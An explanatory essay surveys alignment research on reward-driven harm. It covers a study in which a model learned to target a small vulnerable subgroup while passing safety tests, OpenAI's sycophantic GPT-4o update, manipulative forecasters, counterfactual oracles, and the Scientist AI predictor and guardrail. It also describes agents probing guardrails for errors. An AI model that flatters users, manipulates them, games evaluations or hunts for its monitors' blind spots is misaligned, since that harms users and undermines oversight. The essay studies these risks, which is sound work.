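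When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and treat them differently, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model. They missed the behaviour because they covered a different distribution, probably without the cues that triggered it. A random sample of 150 of the therapy conversations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one user from the 2%.

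The remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but made the model look safer on the public tests. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to discourage users from booking. The same kinds of harm appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

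None of these users were real. Real users may rarely reward such extreme answers, though the 2% result suggests that a small minority who do could be enough to teach a model harmful behavior. Most conversations had only one or two turns, and training over conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. The study is therefore evidence about how training on ratings that reward harm affects a model, but only weak evidence about how common such ratings are.

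In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

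OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that they like it for the wrong reasons, however many users take part. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

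### When preferences change

The theory of performative prediction lets the data depend on the model but keeps the loss function fixed. If a model changes what people want, the standard for judging it changes too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Suppose someone rates an evening of reading at 8 out of 10 and an evening of angry political videos at 3. A recommender shows them the videos for a month, after which they rate the videos at 9 and reading at 2. Replacing reading with videos made their evenings worse by their original preferences (from 8 to 3) but better by their new ones (from 2 to 9). With more data, we could estimate both sets of preferences more precisely, but that wouldn't settle which one to use.

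A system judged by people's final preferences has an incentive to make those preferences easy to satisfy. Judging it by their original preferences instead gives it a reason to obstruct changes that they would later be glad of, such as recovering from an addiction or learning to enjoy difficult music. Adding up satisfaction at each moment doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate, since changing preferences early can raise satisfaction for years. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

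Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to change people's preferences, without adding one to preserve them. People could still change their minds in response to good arguments. But removing the incentive doesn't prevent accidental influence, and someone still has to decide which accidental changes are harmful.

The urgency of the problem depends on how easily AI systems change what people think and want. The simulations of a news service and of chatbot users can't measure this, because the researchers specified how users would react. The GPT-4o episode suggests that real ratings can reward flattery, but it doesn't show whether the flattery changed what users wanted. A study of real users would also have to measure how the shift varies between users, because an average shift of 1 point could mean that 2% of users moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move.

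## Predictors trained to ignore their own effects

Training can unintentionally reward a model for changing its users or its future data. Several researchers have proposed removing that reward while keeping the reward for accuracy. Most of their proposals concern *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions.

### Why honest scoring fails

A *scoring rule* grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is *strictly proper* if forecasters get their highest expected score only by reporting what they believe. Two examples are squared loss with its sign reversed and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The proofs require that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy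 stated this condition explicitly in 1956.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that without this condition, every strictly proper scoring rule can reward inaccurate forecasts. Even when the feedback is weak enough that exactly one forecast would come true, a different forecast can score higher. For squared loss and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most L times its distance from 50%, where L is the strength of the feedback. The earlier coin-tossing example reaches this limit, with an error of 3.3 points. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated feedback, the average error was about as large as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 points and understating another's by 7.

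For yes/no questions, a scoring rule whose penalties grow exponentially with the forecast can make this error as small as desired. In the bank example, where squared loss favours forecasts of 0% and 100%, such a rule can make 55% the best-scoring forecast, and 54% of the banks fail when that forecast is given. But a small error near 67% is then penalised about 600,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%, so a model trained with this rule might learn very little about probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with similarly strong guarantees has this kind of imbalance, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the yes/no case and gives a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

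Accuracy alone may not determine which forecast to publish. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Repeated retraining leads to 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and to 90% if it is above. The AI would be reporting honestly in either case, but a 90% chance of a run is much worse for the bank.

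### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when its answer can't have affected anything:

1. The oracle writes its answer before anyone knows whether people will see it.
2. With a small probability, a random *erasure* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
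3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle maximises its expected reward by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. If 10% of banks would fail without a published forecast, the oracle answers 10%. If publication has the same effect as before, 18% then fail.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast correctly gave the profit a company would earn if no one read it, publishing it raised the actual profit by 30%, so a company with a forecast of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. Because erasures are random, the erased questions are a fair sample of all questions, but their outcomes are those that occur when no one reads the forecast. Predicting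 these outcomes is useful for warnings, since people want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but not for a company that wants to know its actual profit after the forecast is published.

The method also wastes the erased answers, and if only 1% are erased, the oracle gets one training example per hundred questions. After an erasure, someone still has to carry out whatever the question was about. For example, an oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if doctors still test it. And if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer depends on what they will do after reading the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

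### Making forecasters compete

A decision-maker could instead ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. If the list of actions covers every way people might react, the forecasts can affect the outcome only through the choice of action. But the forecaster can still have a reason to lie. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm in which action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25%. An honest forecaster expects a logarithmic score of −0.69, because the decision-maker picks A. If the forecaster claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

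Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and subtracting from each one's score the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains no advantage by steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action, because that raises all the scores equally. Suppose both forecasters claim 20% for A, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster switches to the honest 50%, the decision-maker picks A. The honest forecaster then has an expected score of −0.69 and the other −0.92, so the honest forecaster gains 0.22. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are accurate. No other type of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can achieve this.

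The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and it doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for actions that nobody takes. Forecasts can also influence outcomes if the listed actions are vague. If someone asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order, a forecast that they won't enjoy the meal may lead them to choose a cheap dish. In Hudson's simulations, with eight actions and eight outcomes, competitive scoring prevented manipulation and could remove manipulation that a network had already learned. Ordinary training made forecasts more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions.

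### The Scientist AI design

Counterfactual oracles and competitive scoring are meant to work even if the forecaster cares only about its score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by a team that Yoshua Bengio led, instead tries to prevent training from producing a system with goals. The design is called Scientist AI, and its central part is a *predictor* that estimates the probability that a statement is true. It works as follows:

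1. Software *contextualises* the training data. It records measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and everything else as a communication act, such as "this source claimed X on this date". The record is then true even if X is false.
2. For each claim X, the predictor must also estimate whether X is true, as one possible explanation of why someone claimed it. Users can then ask about X itself, and not just about what people say about X.
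3. The developers fix the dataset and the prior. Training minimises a loss J, which is zero only if the predictor matches the Bayesian posterior on every question.
4. The predictor learns to forecast the effects of its own answers, such as how likely a bank is to fail if the system publishes a forecast of 90%. Training never uses those effects to change the answer.
5. A separate program, the *scaffold*, decides what to release. It looks for an answer that would still be correct after publication. If there are several, as in the bank-run example, it can choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. The rules for this choice are explicit, so people can audit them.
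6. A *guardrail* asks the predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55% but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the number would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the scaffold would withhold the prediction.

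The predictor's training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the effects of deploying a predictor's answers never influence which predictor the developers select. This rules out rewarding any effect, good or bad. The paper also defines this formally. Suppose we swap future events that the prior treats as equally likely, such as heads and tails in future coin tosses, without changing the past. Training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike, so it can't favour a predictor for making heads more common.

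This symmetry doesn't exclude every goal. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down at random and the forecasts affect the odds. A symmetric predictor can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, but it can steer it towards 0. Similarly, in the bank example, a reward for accuracy after publication would favour 0% and 100% equally, so swapping failures and survivals doesn't reveal that the reward encourages steering. So developers also need the explicit ban on using consequences in training.

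### The safety theorem

With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the posterior. In practice, training always falls short of its objective because of approximation, estimation and optimisation errors, as Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. The main theorem of the Scientist AI paper therefore covers imperfect predictors.

The designers specify a harmful event and a limit on how much the whole system, including the guardrail, may raise its log-odds compared with a system that never answers. A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it would exceed this limit according to the posterior. Predictors with nearly the same loss J form a *loss band*. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under random initialisation, before training begins. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies the share in any band. Then at every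 step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because, after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C times its initial share, and therefore at most C × R. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how often training reaches each band, so it is also at most C × R. If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion.

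The theorem requires C to be finite, but that alone doesn't make the bound useful. If training always produced a dangerous predictor, C would be at least 1/R, and the bound would be at least 1. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that R is tiny and that C is not too large. It also assumes that nobody has designed the prior or the dataset so that the posterior itself leads to harm.

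The paper also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. It might not be, because many small risks can each pass the guardrail and add up to a large one, as in the exploding-bandit game. The paper suggests setting a total risk budget and dividing it among the answers.

### Safety relative to the posterior

The earlier Bayesian bounds on harm compared a guardrail's estimates with the true probability of harm. In the new theorem, the posterior is both the training target and the standard for judging harm, so there is no gap between training and deployment to generalise across. The remaining problem is to optimise J until it is close enough to zero, which takes more computing power instead of more data.

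This guarantee is weaker because a predictor can match the posterior and still be wrong. If the dataset contains little about a new hazard, the posterior might put its risk at 0.1% when the true figure is 5%, and a predictor that reproduced the 0.1% would count as safe. The guarantee also still depends on the deployment distribution. The paper's argument for accuracy assumes that large errors become rare among the questions people actually ask, so an unusual question can still get a confident wrong answer.

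The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or adversarial queries. Bengio's team leaves it to other work to study how several predictors interact and whether agents built around a predictor are safe.

These exclusions matter because LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) promotes the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' most advanced AI systems. An agent that keeps proposing plans until the guardrail approves one is in effect searching for the guardrail's errors, as an adaptive attacker would, and it can succeed even if the predictor has no hidden goals. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) acknowledged that developers would have to design agents that don't exploit the guardrail this way, and said he had plans for doing so.

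### Choosing the next model

If developers choose their next model by how well the last one performed in use, they can restore the feedback loop that consequence-invariant training removes. Krueger and colleagues' population-based training had this effect. Suppose one predictor in a million steers events to make its forecasts come true. A company that trains 100 predictors, deploys them all and keeps the one with the best record could raise its chance of keeping such a predictor to one in 10,000.

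Bengio's team answers that their design allows developers to compare saved versions of a predictor only by measures computed from the fixed dataset, not by errors measured after deployment. This rule answers the objection for a single training run if the developers follow it, but it is harder to apply to an industry. Customers will probably prefer the company whose forecasts came true most often, and other companies will copy its methods. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways a predictor's influence on outcomes can arise without direct training for it.

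The rule also has the drawback that developers can't select predictors by their performance in use, which is the most direct evidence of whether they work. A developer who discovers after release that a predictor gives bad medical forecasts will want to replace it. Replacing it selects against a consequence, even if the only reason is that the forecasts were wrong.

### Learning from later data

A later dataset will contain the effects of earlier answers. If a predictor publishes a 90% forecast for the banks in the example, the next dataset will record that 82% failed. Bengio's team allows developers to add such records to later training data as ordinary observations. They answer the objection by arguing that each training run treats its dataset as fixed, so the current predictor gains nothing by influencing the data its successor will learn from.

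This removes the predictor's reward for influencing outcomes, but its forecasts still influence them. The next predictor could infer that the forecast caused many of the failures only if the data include outcomes under different forecasts. If every bank received the same forecast, the data would fit several theories about its effect, and the posterior would depend heavily on the prior. The paper proposes deliberately creating small cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

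The guarantee for later runs also depends on earlier predictors being safe. A dangerous predictor could distort the records its successor learns from, and the theorem assumes that this has not happened. If the assumptions hold for each new predictor whenever all the earlier ones were safe, the chance that at least one of 20 successive predictors is dangerous is at most 20 times the bound for a single predictor.

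### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument that R is tiny starts from how many errors a serious harm would require. Bengio compares making that many errors to winning at Go by chance. If one move in 100 is good enough and a win takes 100 such moves, a random player wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements per user, and 1% of predictors make any given error. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

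The paper presents this number as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the number could be very different, because a single tendency to underestimate psychological harm could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 1,000 in some loss band had this tendency, R would be at least 0.001. Bengio's team replies that broad errors would usually put a predictor in a different loss band. The problem remains in the main theorem, because R is the largest share in any band. A more detailed version in the appendix treats each band separately, so a dangerous band matters less if training rarely reaches it. The appendix also acknowledges that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

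The Go example also shows why C matters. Winning players are extremely rare among random players, but training finds them because it rewards winning. Bengio's team argues that consequence-invariant training does not reward harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if harm happened to correlate with something it does reward, such as accuracy.

Some critics think this correlation is likely. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the model that best predicts the data will probably be a consequentialist, which chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems can handle a wider range of problems. A commenter objects that developers fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate, rather than giving an agent the task of making its predictions match reality. Bengio's team adds that a predictor with a hidden goal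 would have to make coordinated errors about harm, and that training penalises such errors if it includes enough questions about harm. Nobody can compute the posterior on those questions exactly, so the penalty works only as well as developers can estimate it.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, an earlier paper on Scientist AI, one commenter liked the direction but doubted that it gave any assurance of safety. Another view was that the distinction between reinforcement learning and Scientist AI breaks down at high capability. Someone defended a weaker claim in reply, that the more training rewards outcomes, the more likely it is to produce a dangerous agent. This is plausible and would be a reason to prefer consequence-invariant training, but it doesn't give a value for C or R.

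Experiments could refute the rarity premise more easily than confirm it. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands, and finding many would show that R is large. Independent random initialisations are i.i.d., so the rule of three applies to them. Showing that the dangerous share of a band is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion networks from that band. Even one network with a loss as low as a trained predictor's would be hard to find, because random networks almost never predict well.
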